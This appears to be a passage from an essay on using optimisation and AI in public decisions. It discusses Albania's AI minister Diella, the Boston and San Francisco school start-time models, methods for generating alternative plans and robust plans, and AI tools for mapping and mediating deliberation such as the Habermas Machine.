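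Levine suspects that AI's rules are worse than those of law, democracy or science, though he admits to a bias. He fears that people will accept AI's answers anyway, because their own are not definitely better and AI's are instant and cost little. People would then lose many decision-making jobs, along with the value of deciding things for themselves. He predicts this without evidence of how readily people would accept such answers. In Koster and colleagues' investment game, players did vote for the AI's rule over the alternatives, but they had first spent ten rounds seeing how it affected them.

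Wide acceptance would matter, but it would not settle the question of standing. If 70% of a city were content to let software choose the route, the householders in its path could still ask why the majority's acceptance should bind them. They could ask the same about a majority vote, and the usual answer is that they had a say and can try to reverse the decision at the next election. A city that wanted to use the software would need a similar answer.

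### Compared with officials

It would be unfair to reject a machine for faults that are worse in the people it replaces. Officials also make mistakes, serve the interests of people close to them and put off difficult decisions. DWP overpaid an estimated £9.5 billion in benefits in 2024–25, or 3.3% of what it spent on them, and auditors have qualified their opinion of its accounts for 37 years running because of fraud and error. DWP also intended to write a delivery plan for its 2018 anti-fraud strategy but never did, which the National Audit Office attributes to the pandemic. Robodebt itself was a failure of ministers and officials, who chose the method and kept it going.

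This argument is strong where people agree on what a mistake is. The law sets the correct amount of each benefit, so an auditor can estimate what share of the money was paid incorrectly and compare a machine's record with a caseworker's. An auditor could not calculate a similar error rate for where a city put its freeways, because people disagree about where they should go.

A bad rule in a national system can harm hundreds of thousands of people before anyone stops it, while a careless caseworker harms only the people on one caseload. But the harm from a single rule is easier to trace and reverse. Australia could identify the debts based on income averaging and cancel them all together. It would have been much harder to find and undo the effects of prejudice among a thousand caseworkers who had each used their own judgement.

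### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's government used the comparative argument when it appointed an AI system, Diella, to its cabinet in September 2025. Diella had started that January as a chatbot that helped citizens use public services online. Edi Rama, the prime minister, promised that Diella would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Firstpost reported that responsibility for awarding them would pass step by step from the ministries to Diella. Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted until the speaker suspended the parliamentary debate after 25 minutes.

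Albania has not handed tender decisions to Diella, its AI minister. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, described Diella in February as technically still a chatbot, and an IT expert told her there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) noted that the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. On 17 November Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement (Koha Jonë, *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve*, 2026). In the speech, which the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* prints in full, he said the government was ready to start building the electronic system. Diella is to supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending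 limits and the evaluation of bids. The agency's introduction adds that humans will still make the decisions.

Albania's case shows where responsibility for an AI minister has fallen so far, though it cannot show whether one would award contracts more honestly than people do. A decree of 19 September 2025, quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, makes Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of the virtual ministry. The Lowy Institute's *Albania's AI-generated minister* reports a worry that politicians will use such avatars as scapegoats, which the decree formally makes harder. The actor Anila Bisha sued over the use of her face and voice for the avatar, naming Rama, the Council of Ministers, the state IT agency and a private company as defendants. The government denies her claims.

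ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) notes the irony that AKSHI, the IT agency that developed Diella, is now under investigation itself. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. IntelliNews reports that the agency's director and deputy director face charges, and that the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

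These are allegations about people rather than software, but they make it hard to rely on a system to remove corruption when the people who control it may be corrupt. An official can rig a tender without bribing whoever scores the bids, by writing a specification that only one company can meet. Even a machine that cannot be bribed will then award the contract to that company.

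## Using optimisation to produce options

A council can ask an optimiser for a range of plans and keep the choice for itself. Two American school districts, working with overlapping teams of researchers, used optimisation to change their school start times. Boston's software produced one timetable, which the school committee approved in December 2017 and the district withdrew about two weeks later. San Francisco's officials used faster software to look through many timetables and chose one, which took effect in August 2021.

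School start times matter to a district mainly because of buses. A bus that drops pupils at one school at 7:30 can go on to serve another at 8:30, but if both schools open at 8:30, the district needs two buses. Staggering start times saves money, but some children then have to start very early or finish very late.

### One timetable for Boston

In 2017 a team from MIT won a competition to design better bus routes for Boston's public schools. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* (Bertsimas, Delarue and colleagues, 2020) reports that the new routes cut the fleet by 7%. The district then worked with the same team on what time each of its 125 schools should start the day.

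Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin set out the model in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (2019). Let *a*(*s*, *t*) be 1 if school *s* starts at time *t* and 0 if it doesn't, with exactly one time for each school. In simplified form, the optimiser looks for the timetable with the lowest

total = Σ *c*(*s*, *t*, *s*′, *t*′) · *a*(*s*, *t*) · *a*(*s*′, *t*′) + Σ *p*(*s*, *t*) · *a*(*s*, *t*)

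The first sum runs over pairs of schools and estimates the cost of transport. If two schools need ten buses each and open at the same time, the pair needs 20. If they open an hour apart and eight of the buses can do both runs, the pair needs 12. The second sum adds penalties for times that are bad for a particular school, such as a high school opening before 8 a.m. The community's objectives enter the model through these penalties, and somebody has to decide how many buses each one is worth.

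The software took about half an hour to search a space of roughly 10^120 timetables, and it did very well by the district's own measures. The share of high-school students starting before 8 a.m. would have fallen from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils leaving after 4 p.m. from 33% to 15%. Bertsimas and colleagues put the extra saving at $12 million a year. In *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), the law professor Ellen Goodman adds that the new timetable would have shared good times more fairly. Under the old one, a start between 8 and 9 a.m. was the most common only among white students, 39% of whom had it. Under the new one, about 54% of students in each major racial group would have had it.

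On 6 December (WBZ NewsRadio, *Boston Public Schools Not Changing School Times*, 2017), the school committee unanimously approved the plan. Families then looked up their own schools. WBUR (2017) reported that 105 of the 125 schools would have new times, with a median change of an hour. Some elementary schools would have moved from 9:30 to 7:15. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and parents brought signs reading "Families over algorithms" to a committee meeting. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable. In his letter, he still maintained that it would have achieved the district's goal, but conceded that it disrupted families more than the district had intended (Dorchester Reporter, *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*).

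One explanation is that better-off families were defending an advantage. Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab had co-signed a newspaper article against the plan, then changed his view after meeting the researchers. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he recalls a photograph they showed him in which nearly all the protesters were white, although white families made up only about 15% of the school population. He also suspects that families who liked the new times took less notice. But the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and a group of civil rights lawyers also opposed the plan, arguing that poorer households have less flexibility and would find it harder to adjust. The district counted how many children in each group got a good time, which doesn't measure how hard it is for a parent on shift work to get a child to school at 7:15.

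### A spreadsheet for San Francisco

In December 2020, the chief of operations for San Francisco's schools contacted Arthur Delarue, who had worked on the Boston plan as a student. He and his colleagues Zhen Lian and Sébastien Martin wanted to take a different approach this time. They aimed for schedules that were "good enough" and would not push busing far over budget, he told UVA Darden, the business school where he now teaches.

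They replaced Boston's detailed estimate of transport costs with a much simpler one, which cut the time to produce a timetable from 30 minutes to tens of seconds. They also narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand good timetables and put the tool in a Google spreadsheet. An official could tick a box to impose a constraint, such as keeping a certain school out of the earliest slot, and see the best timetables that met it.

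The speed changes how people can use the model. Suppose a committee wants to try 40 constraints one after another. At 30 minutes each, the computing takes 20 hours, so in practice the committee will send its questions to the researchers and wait. At 30 seconds each, it takes 20 minutes, and the committee can think of the next question while looking at the last answer. In a talk titled *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Lian described the usual situation as a chicken-and-egg dilemma, because policymakers know what matters but can't solve the scheduling problem, while researchers can solve it but don't know what matters. Delarue, Lian and Martin modelled the two groups mathematically in a paper of the same title and concluded that reducing how much each group has to wait for the other helps more than making either one faster at its own job.

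It was reasonable to accept a cruder cost estimate in return. An error of a few buses could make the software miss the cheapest timetable, but officials were looking for one that they could defend and the district could afford.

By April 2021 the San Francisco Unified School District had decided that each school would start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. The district explained that the 50-minute gaps let one bus serve three schools (SFUSD, 2021). The new schedule also had many neighbouring elementary schools finish at the same time so that their teachers could train together. A planner could have included that aim in the model only if somebody had thought of it beforehand.

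### Other reasons for the different result

The contrast between Boston and San Francisco is only weak evidence that Boston failed because it received one answer and San Francisco succeeded because it could explore, since the two cities differed in so many other ways. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) comes close to giving that explanation, quoting Lian on giving the district tools to explore instead of an "optimal" schedule.

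| | Boston, 2017 | San Francisco, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to compute a timetable | About 30 minutes | Tens of seconds |
| Schools given a new time | 84% | 62% |
| Size of the changes | Median of an hour | An hour or more at 12% of schools |
| Expected saving per year | $12 million or more | $3 million to $5.5 million |
| Legal deadline | None | State law, by July 2022 |
| Families' routine at the time | Ordinary school year | Return from remote teaching |

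California had passed a law requiring later starts for older students, so San Francisco's officials could not abandon the project as Boston's did. Because of the pandemic, families also hadn't used the old timetable for over a year, and Delarue called the reopening an opportunity to start with a clean slate. Parents who have already rearranged their mornings twice may object less to doing it again, or may at least have no settled routine to keep.

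San Francisco's changes were also much smaller. The researchers describe updating the schedule at all 133 schools, but the district's announcement lists 48 that kept their start times because they already fitted one of the three slots. Its categories cover 127 schools, of which 79 moved and 15 moved by an hour or more. These put the median change between 15 and 30 minutes. The tool may deserve some credit for that, since officials who can see the disruption can ask for less of it. But a district whose start times are already close to the new timetable would find the change easier with any method.

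Boston was also more careful than the story implies. Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation given three weeks before the vote, reports survey answers from 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff, as well as 17 meetings. It has a section on trade-offs and describes a tool for showing which combinations of start times were possible. The officials knew that they could not please everybody. When 76 parents at one large elementary school rated the possible start times, each one had at least one parent who liked it and at least one who disliked it. One parent concluded that the district should take preferences "largely off the table" and focus on sleep and efficiency.

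Boston's families had not been able to try the model themselves. Answering a survey about whether 8 a.m. suits you is quite different from seeing a timetable that sends your daughter to school at 7:15. Ito and Goodman both think a public tool for exploring the trade-offs would have helped. Goodman suggests that people who used an early version might have chosen more stability, which she notes would have meant less equity in this case. She also allows that too many families may have found the change unacceptable, however well it was explained. The same doubt applies to San Francisco's success, because the published accounts mostly describe policymakers, rather than parents, using the spreadsheet.

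The follow-up survey is inconclusive. INFORMS describes a survey of nearly 28,000 elementary-school families and staff in which a majority approved of the changes. But Georgia Tech's *Surprise?* (2023), a student's poster about what seems to be the same survey, reports 6,304 responses, so the larger number may be the people invited to answer. Average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, and slightly below the midpoint among African American families. It was 4.09 among families who got their first choice of start time, 2.73 among those who got their second, and 1.84 among those who got their third. People seem to have judged the reform largely by the start time they got. The gap would probably be smaller if the exploratory process had reconciled families to start times they didn't want.

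According to SFUSD (2022), the survey also went only to elementary schools and schools that combine elementary and middle grades. It therefore missed the families of high-school students, whose sleep was one of the main reasons for the change.

San Francisco shows that officials can use an optimiser to explore options and then carry out a citywide plan, but it doesn't show that exploring options is why the plan was carried out. The case for asking software for several plans must therefore rest mainly on an argument about models that predates both timetables.

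### Asking for plans that are nearly as good

In the 1970s, some engineers who built optimisation models for water and waste systems began to doubt that they should give public agencies the optimum. Jon Liebman, in *Some Simple-Minded Observations on the Role of Optimization in Public Systems Decision-Making* (1976), argued that public problems involve too many parties with conflicting aims for a model to resolve, and that models should be used to help people understand the problem. Downey Brill, in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979), added that models should generate alternatives for planners to judge, amend and use to prompt ideas of their own.

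Brill starts from the fact that every model leaves something out. If the omissions matter, the plan people would like best on reflection is probably not the one with the highest score. It may well be one that scores a little worse but does well on whatever the modeller forgot. Nobody can search for that plan directly, since the missing consideration isn't in the model. But a planner can use the model to find plans that score nearly as well as the top one and differ from one another as much as possible, then show them to people who may notice what was missing.

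The method is now called modelling to generate alternatives. Brill, Shou-Yuh Chang and Lewis Hopkins published an early version in 1982 and named it "hop, skip and jump":

1. Find the cheapest plan.
2. Decide how much extra cost is tolerable, say 10%. This allowance is the slack. Keep only plans that cost no more than the cheapest plan plus the slack.
3. Among those plans, find the one that makes the least use of whatever the earlier plans relied on.
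4. Add it to the list and repeat step 3 until no new plan turns up.

For example, a region might need 100 units of electricity from wind, solar or geothermal power, with at most 60 units from any one source. A unit costs £10 million from wind, £11 million from solar and £12 million from geothermal. The cheapest plan uses 60 units of wind and 40 of solar and costs £1,040 million. A slack of 10% allows any plan that costs up to £1,144 million.

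The first plan used wind and solar, so the software now looks for the affordable plan that uses the least of the two combined. That plan uses geothermal up to its limit of 60 and fills the rest with wind, the cheapest way to do so. Wind has now appeared in two plans and the other sources in one each. The software weights each source by that count, so wind gets the largest weight and the next plan uses none.

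| Plan | Wind | Solar | Geothermal | Cost (£ million) | Above the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 60 | 40 | 0 | 1,040 | – |
| First alternative | 40 | 0 | 60 | 1,120 | 7.7% |
| Second alternative | 0 | 60 | 40 | 1,140 | 9.6% |

Every source has now appeared twice, so the procedure has no reason to avoid one more than another and it stops.

Suppose the people who live on the region's only windy hill don't want turbines there. The model has no measure of landscape, and an ordinary optimiser would have returned the plan with the most wind. The list includes a plan with no turbines, which costs £100 million more than the cheapest plan. The residents and everyone else can now argue about whether the hill is worth £100 million, which is much better than arguing about whether the software was right.

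The region can also mix the plans. Because this model just adds costs together, any blend of affordable plans is also affordable. Taking a third of each plan gives a third of the power from each source for £1,100 million. But a school district can't average a timetable that opens a school at 7:50 with one that opens it at 9:30, so it needs the software to search separately for each compromise.

Energy researchers now do this on a large scale. Pickering, Lombardi and Pfenninger modelled a Europe that burns no fossil fuels and imports no energy, in *Diversity of options to eliminate fossil fuels and reach carbon neutrality across the entire European energy system* (2022). They found 441 designs that cost at most about 10% more than the cheapest. The designs differed greatly in which technologies they used and where, so a government that dislikes one design usually has alternatives, which it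 would not know about if it were shown only the cheapest.

The number of plans depends partly on the method, since the researchers could have run it longer or asked for bigger differences between plans. But 441 is enough to undermine any claim that the cheapest plan is the only sensible one. The 10% margin is well within the error of most forecasts of what a technology will cost in thirty years, so the plan a model ranks first may turn out to be more expensive than many that it ranks lower.

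### Frontiers and school zones

Modelling to generate alternatives keeps one measure and looks for varied plans that score near the top on it. If the modellers have listed several criteria and can't agree on weights, they can compute the Pareto frontier instead. The usual objection to weights is that people disagree about them, as in the freeway example. A less obvious drawback is that some plans on the frontier would not come first under any set of weights.

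Suppose one timetable saves $12 million and moves 105 schools, another saves $6 million and moves 60, and a third saves $3 million and moves 20. All three are on the frontier, since none is better than another on both criteria. If a committee scores each timetable by its savings minus a penalty for every school moved, the middle one beats the cautious one only if the penalty is below $75,000 per school, and beats the drastic one only if it is above about $133,000. No penalty satisfies both conditions, so the committee would never find the compromise by changing the penalty.

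If the committee asks for the largest saving that moves no more than 60 schools, the software returns the middle timetable. To trace a whole frontier, a program repeatedly fixes a limit on one criterion, optimises the other, then shifts the limit. San Francisco's tick-boxes therefore did more than save officials some arithmetic, because people who set limits ("not before 8:00 at my school") can reach compromises that they could not find by adjusting weights with sliders.

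San Francisco has also used frontiers for the harder job of drawing school zones. After voting in 2018 to replace its citywide system of school choice, the district planned to divide the city into zones and let families choose among the schools in their own zone. It wanted integrated schools, short journeys, and more certainty about where a child would go. Because different groups live in different parts of the city, integration conflicts with short journeys.

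Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer, in *Optimization Meets Participation*, say the task has many traits of a wicked problem, and they designed their software accordingly. A stakeholder sets limits, the software draws maps that meet them, and the stakeholder revises the limits after seeing the maps. People often couldn't say in advance what mattered to them. They discovered that they objected to a zone split by a highway or a steep hill when they saw one on a map. Rittel had said that a client can't brief a planner fully in advance, but here the client doesn't need to, because the software can draw the next map quickly.

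When the researchers simulated families' choices, only maps that divided the city into six large zones reduced both the number of high-poverty schools and the share of historically underserved students attending them. Maps with 18 small zones kept children closer to home but left segregation about the same. The board can use these results to see that none of the maps the software found achieved both goals, and to estimate roughly how much of one it would give up for the other.

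The board hasn't yet had to give anything up. In December 2020 it approved zones in principle but drew no boundaries, which Jeloudar and colleagues say deferred the difficult debates. The district planned to start in 2024–25 but has since delayed beyond 2026–27. For the final step, the researchers plan to have each stakeholder state preferences over the maps, then combine those preferences by standard voting methods. Arrow's theorem applies to those methods however good the maps are.

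Sometimes a plan can serve several competing goals better than people assume. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (Gillani, 2025) reports finding plans that simultaneously improve socioeconomic integration, shorten transport and keep classmates together as they move between schools. Where such plans exist, the dispute arose partly because people hadn't searched for them. The paper also describes how hard it is to build political will for change in a polarised climate, a difficulty that better maps don't remove.

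### Plans that survive several futures

All of these methods assume that the model correctly predicts what each plan will do, which nobody can take for granted under deep uncertainty. In *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* (2016), Jan Kwakkel, Warren Walker and Marjolijn Haasnoot argue that methods developed for deep uncertainty suit wicked problems. With these methods, analysts can run the model under each side's assumptions and see which plans still perform well, without first getting everyone to accept one forecast.

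Robust decision-making is the best known of these methods. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), written at RAND. Analysts run each of a few candidate plans through many possible futures, often thousands, instead of planning for one predicted future. They then look for conditions that the failures share, such as expensive fuel combined with slow growth. They use what they find to repair the plan or design a new one, then test it against the futures again.

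The electricity plans illustrate this. Suppose the region can spend at most £1,300 million, and experts think that any one of the three sources might cost 50% more than expected. Costs are in millions of pounds.

| Plan | As expected | Wind dearer | Solar dearer | Geothermal dearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No geothermal (the cheapest) | 1,040 | 1,340 | 1,260 | 1,040 |
| No solar | 1,120 | 1,320 | 1,120 | 1,480 |
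| No wind | 1,140 | 1,140 | 1,470 | 1,380 |
| A third of each | 1,100 | 1,267 | 1,283 | 1,300 |

The cheapest plan exceeds the budget if wind costs more than expected. The even mixture costs £60 million more than the cheapest plan if prices are as expected, but it stays within the budget in all four futures, though only just in the last. An optimiser given the expected prices would never have proposed the even mixture. People who disagree about which technology will disappoint could still agree on it for different reasons.

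As with the planting schemes, adding one more future can remove the mixture's advantage. If solar and geothermal both become 50% more expensive, the mixture costs about £1,483 million, while the cheapest plan costs £1,260 million. Each plan now fails in one future out of five, so counting failures no longer distinguishes them. A computer can generate ten thousand futures, which helps against simple oversights, but people still choose which quantities it varies and over what ranges.

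Stress tests of this kind also work better for disagreement about causes than for disagreement about aims. If a plan stays within budget in every future tested, people who don't want turbines on the hill still have reason to object to it.

### Who sets the slack, the criteria and the display

When an optimiser produces options, people still make the final choice, but several earlier choices determine which options they see. In the electricity example, whoever sets the slack, which looks like the most technical of these choices, decides how much can be spent to keep turbines off the hill. Cutting the slack from 10% to 5% caps the cost at £1,092 million, and every plan within that cap needs at least 24 units of wind. The residents of the hill would learn that all the alternatives include turbines and might reasonably give up, although a plan without turbines exists for about £48 million more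 than the cap.

A city could avoid much of this by publishing the lists for several values of the slack, or by reporting the smallest slack at which each group's main objection goes away, which is 9.6% for the hill. Finding that number takes almost no computation, and the residents would learn far more from it than from a list of plans that all disappoint them.

The criteria are harder to repair, because software can only vary the things it represents. It found a plan without turbines because wind was one of the variables. If the residents had objected to who owned the power stations, no amount of searching would have produced a plan with different owners. One Bostonian objected that the timetable had given a much earlier start to the Henderson, a school designed to include disabled children alongside everyone else. In the Dorchester Reporter's *Parents are pushing back on rescheduled school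 start times*, she asks whether anybody had thought of pulling it out of the mix. The team could easily have exempted one school, but somebody had to raise the problem, and she learned of it only after the district published the timetable.

Sometimes a model contains the right variables but lacks the data needed to identify a good plan. Boston's software could move every school's start time, so its near-optimal timetables must have differed in how many families had children starting at three different times. Unless it had data linking siblings across schools, it could not identify the timetables that left fewer families in that position.

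How the options are displayed also matters. Thousands of near-optimal timetables are no more useful to a school board than one unless something sorts them, and the sorting favours some plans over others. Boston's presentation gave averages and shares, which suit an administrator looking at the whole district but not a parent who wants to look up two particular schools. Ito describes a simulation, published by *The Boston Globe* after the plan had been abandoned, in which readers could change the priority given to cost, parents' preferences or students' health and see how the others changed. He thinks it would have been extremely useful from the start.

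Goodman would go further and add what she calls a due process tool, which would show a family how changing their own school's time would affect everyone else. The idea is attractive because it treats an objection as a proposal. If moving one school to 8:30 requires two more buses and pushes another school to 7:15, the objectors can see whom they would be asking to start earlier instead. But the tool might also worsen the conflict. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) judged that the algorithm had fuelled the conflict by making the choices stark. Before the algorithm existed, few parents had considered how their child's start time was connected to a teenager's sleep across the city.

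Language models may soon do much of the work of displaying options, because they let people explore them without a spreadsheet. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, tested this on a smaller version of the San Francisco problem with ten schools and three start times, which gives 59,049 possible timetables. One language model, the agent, ran the optimiser, and another played a stakeholder, such as a principal worried about early mornings. Each stakeholder had a hidden utility function that scored every timetable, but spoke in ordinary language. Over nearly 3,500 conversations, the agent found the stakeholder's best timetable 65% of the time, compared with 17% when it had only one exchange. Stakeholders tried to explain everything at the start in both cases, but some of their preferences emerged only after they saw a concrete timetable and answered questions.

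Agents with purpose-built tools did better than general chatbots, which sometimes made modelling mistakes that nobody noticed. The gap shrank with newer models. Even a competent agent has to turn "try not to change things too much" into a formula. It could count the schools whose times change, add up the minutes of change across all schools, or limit the largest change at any one school, and each formula would favour different families. A parent using the agent would probably never learn which formula it had used unless it said so unprompted.

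The experiment also fixed each stakeholder's preferences in advance, so there was a right answer to find. Real principals may be less sure what they want. Each conversation also served only one person. A principal who dreads early starts and a transport manager with a budget to meet would get different timetables, each the best for the person who asked, but the district can run only one.

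## Using AI to map disagreement and help people deliberate

The principal and the transport manager will eventually have to argue about the timetable. Rittel thought planning should mostly consist of such arguments. He and Webber called it "an argumentative process", in which people gradually form a picture of the problem and its solution by criticising what others propose. A computer can help with this without producing a plan. It can track what people disagree about, or it can search for wording they would all accept, which is another optimisation problem.

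### Rittel's issue maps

In 1970 Rittel and Werner Kunz proposed the issue-based information system (IBIS) to organise these arguments. The abstract of their paper, which the CogNexus Institute reproduces, lists issues, questions of fact, positions and arguments among the system's elements. An issue is a question in dispute, and a position is one possible answer to it. *Issue-Based Information Systems for Design* (Noble and Rittel, 1988) explains that an argument supports or objects to a position or another argument. Discussing one issue raises others, which people then treat in the same way.

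Suppose a council is considering whether to close Mill Street, which has a school and a row of shops, to cars. A small map of the dispute might look like this:

| No. | Element | Content | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Issue | Should the council close Mill Street to cars? | – |
| 2 | Position | Close it permanently | Answers 1 |
| 3 | Position | Close it at weekends | Answers 1 |
| 4 | Position | Leave it open | Answers 1 |
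| 5 | Argument | Traffic endangers children walking to school | Supports 2, objects to 3 and 4 |
| 6 | Argument | Shops would lose customers who drive | Objects to 2 |
| 7 | Argument | Hardly any customers drive | Objects to 6 |
| 8 | Question of fact | How do customers reach the shops? | Bears on 6 and 7 |
| 9 | Issue | Where would disabled customers park? | Arises from 2 |
| 10 | Issue | Why do so many parents drive to the school? | Lies behind 1 |

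The council can settle the conflict between arguments 6 and 7 by counting how many customers drive. If a third of them do, people still have to weigh the children's safety against the lost trade. The map also shows that compromising on a weekend closure would do nothing for children who walk to school on weekdays. According to item 10, the traffic may be a symptom of another problem, such as a cancelled school bus. Noble and Rittel thought that involving more people early made it more likely that someone would raise a question like that. They also wanted outsiders to be able to trace how a decision came about.

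By 1970 government agencies were trying out three versions of IBIS run by hand. Gerry Stahl recounts in *Rittel* that the paper systems soon proved unwieldy. In 1972 Rittel called the bureaucratic effort of running one "abominable". He hoped computers would take over the administration. Several programs followed in the 1980s, including one that he and Noble described, but they mainly stored and displayed the map. Somebody still had to read every letter, decide whether each sentence was a position, an argument or a new issue, and link it to the rest.

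Rittel did not want the computer to settle the issues itself. He and Kunz compared a good information system to glasses, which "do not see instead of you".

### Language models as map-makers

Language models can now do much of the reading and sorting. They are good at identifying which side someone is on, but much less consistent at identifying what the person is arguing. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food-assistance payments. On a sample of 150 comments, the models were 93% to 96% accurate at identifying whether the writer supported the rule. When they were free to name the main argument in their own words, all four chose the same one for only 1.4% of the comments, and they gave three or four different answers for 78%. The researchers grouped labels that meant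 the same thing before counting, though some of the remaining differences may still be only in wording.

An expert-written list of 17 fixed arguments raised full agreement to 30%. Even then, individual models picked the same argument as the human labeller only 41% to 70% of the time. Najera and colleagues think the list hid much of the disagreement without resolving it.

The label a model gives a comment in an issue map can favour one remedy over another. A convenience-store worker wrote that the shop already stocked more fresh food than before, that it had other customers to serve, and that perishable goods would spoil if the rule required a fixed number on display. One model labelled this comment as inventory waste, and the others labelled it as a burden on small businesses. The government could address waste by letting shops stock more tinned food, but it could address the burden by exempting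 small shops.

The four readings can also be useful together. In a smaller test, a human reader labelled 40 comments, then changed 21 of those labels after seeing the models' labels. Nine of the new labels matched nothing that the reader or any model had suggested in the first round. The test involved only one person reading comments about one rule, but it suggests that a planner might do better to compare several maps than to look for the most accurate model.

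Drafting a map therefore now takes little effort, and most of the remaining work is checking it. The people who made the arguments are best placed to check it. If each item links to the original comment, the shop worker can see that "inventory waste" covers only half of what she meant and ask for a second entry. People also still weigh the arguments themselves, although any argument omitted from the map gets no weight.

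### The Habermas Machine

Mapping an argument doesn't end it, and some arguments last many years. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how Americans revised the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys. The old algorithm considered time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient could expect to gain. Critics questioned whether it was fair to older people and whether it took enough account of urgency. It took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation to arrive at a new objective function, which weighed ten variables. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the new algorithm.

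Google DeepMind built a system to help groups find common ground much faster. It is called the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it mostly on groups of five. It works as follows:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
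2. A language model uses the opinions to write many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the leading candidates.
5. The participants rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each person privately criticises the winner. The first model writes revised candidates, and the group goes through steps 3 to 5 again.

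A full round takes about 15 minutes. The rule in steps 4 and 5 keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which matters when one model has written all the candidates.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In 75 of the groups, one member acted as a human mediator, after some training and with the promise of a bonus for each winning statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. Because the mediators were amateurs, the result shows that the task is hard for an ordinary person but doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional. The machine ran on Chinchilla, a language model that is now several generations old, so a newer model might do better.

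Groups also ended up less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group that splits three to two scores 20 and one that splits four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40, so this is roughly the same as a net gain of one person for the majority in every fifth group. People who only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change. But views converged by a similar amount in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from having a mediator, whether human or AI.

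The same team repeated the procedure with a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, selected to represent the UK population, and got similar results. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly heard no expert witnesses, and the machine cannot check facts, so if a group starts with a false belief, its final statement may be well written but still repeat that belief.

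### Optimising for endorsement

The Habermas Machine is itself an optimiser. It chooses among candidate statements, and its objective function is the voting rule applied to the predicted rankings. According to Tessler, Evans and colleagues, this simulated election contributed more to people's endorsement than any other part of the system. Endorsement is a reasonable goal, but it's a proxy for having settled the disagreement.

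Suppose five residents discuss Mill Street and the machine has three candidate statements: the council should close the street (C), the council should leave it open (O), and the street should be safe for children and good for shops (V). Two residents rank them C-V-O, two rank them O-V-C, and the fifth ranks them V-C-O. V beats both C and O by three votes to two, so it wins under the machine's voting rule. Everyone can accept V, but the council still doesn't know whether to close the street.

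The survey answers are consistent with some of this happening. After 60% of discussions, participants reported that their view had not changed. After 67%, they said the group's statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Participants must therefore have given both answers at least 27% of the time. In those cases, the machine's statement either put the participant's view better than they had themselves or was broad enough to cover it.

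If a statement is vague, participants can say in their critiques that it dodges the question. They can also use critiques to defend a minority view, and the evidence suggests that this works. In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average. By a measure of text similarity, its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. People's own positions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. These experiments therefore give little support to the fear that the machine simply drowns out minorities, though a group of five can contain only a few minorities.

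Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects to making agreement the goal. The design gives a group no way to discover that its members' positions are irreconcilable. Participants write, rank and criticise alone, and never answer each other directly. Palomo Hernández argues that treating agreement as the goal misreads Habermas, for whom people must be open to agreement but need not reach it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's similar objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberating.

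Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can describe a settled disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) also points out that designers could prompt the machine to highlight where people differ. The machine could produce such statements. One for Mill Street could record that three residents would close the street for the children's sake and two would keep it open for the shops' sake, which would be far more useful to the council than V. But the machine will give the residents V if they slightly prefer its warmer wording.

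Palomo Hernández also accuses the designers of taking a utilitarian view of fairness by having the machine add up everyone's predicted approval. This criticism fits an earlier version from 2022 better than the Habermas Machine, which uses rankings. Changing the voting rule could protect minorities further. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) develops rules under which, roughly, a group with 40% of the members can block the 40% of possible statements it likes least.

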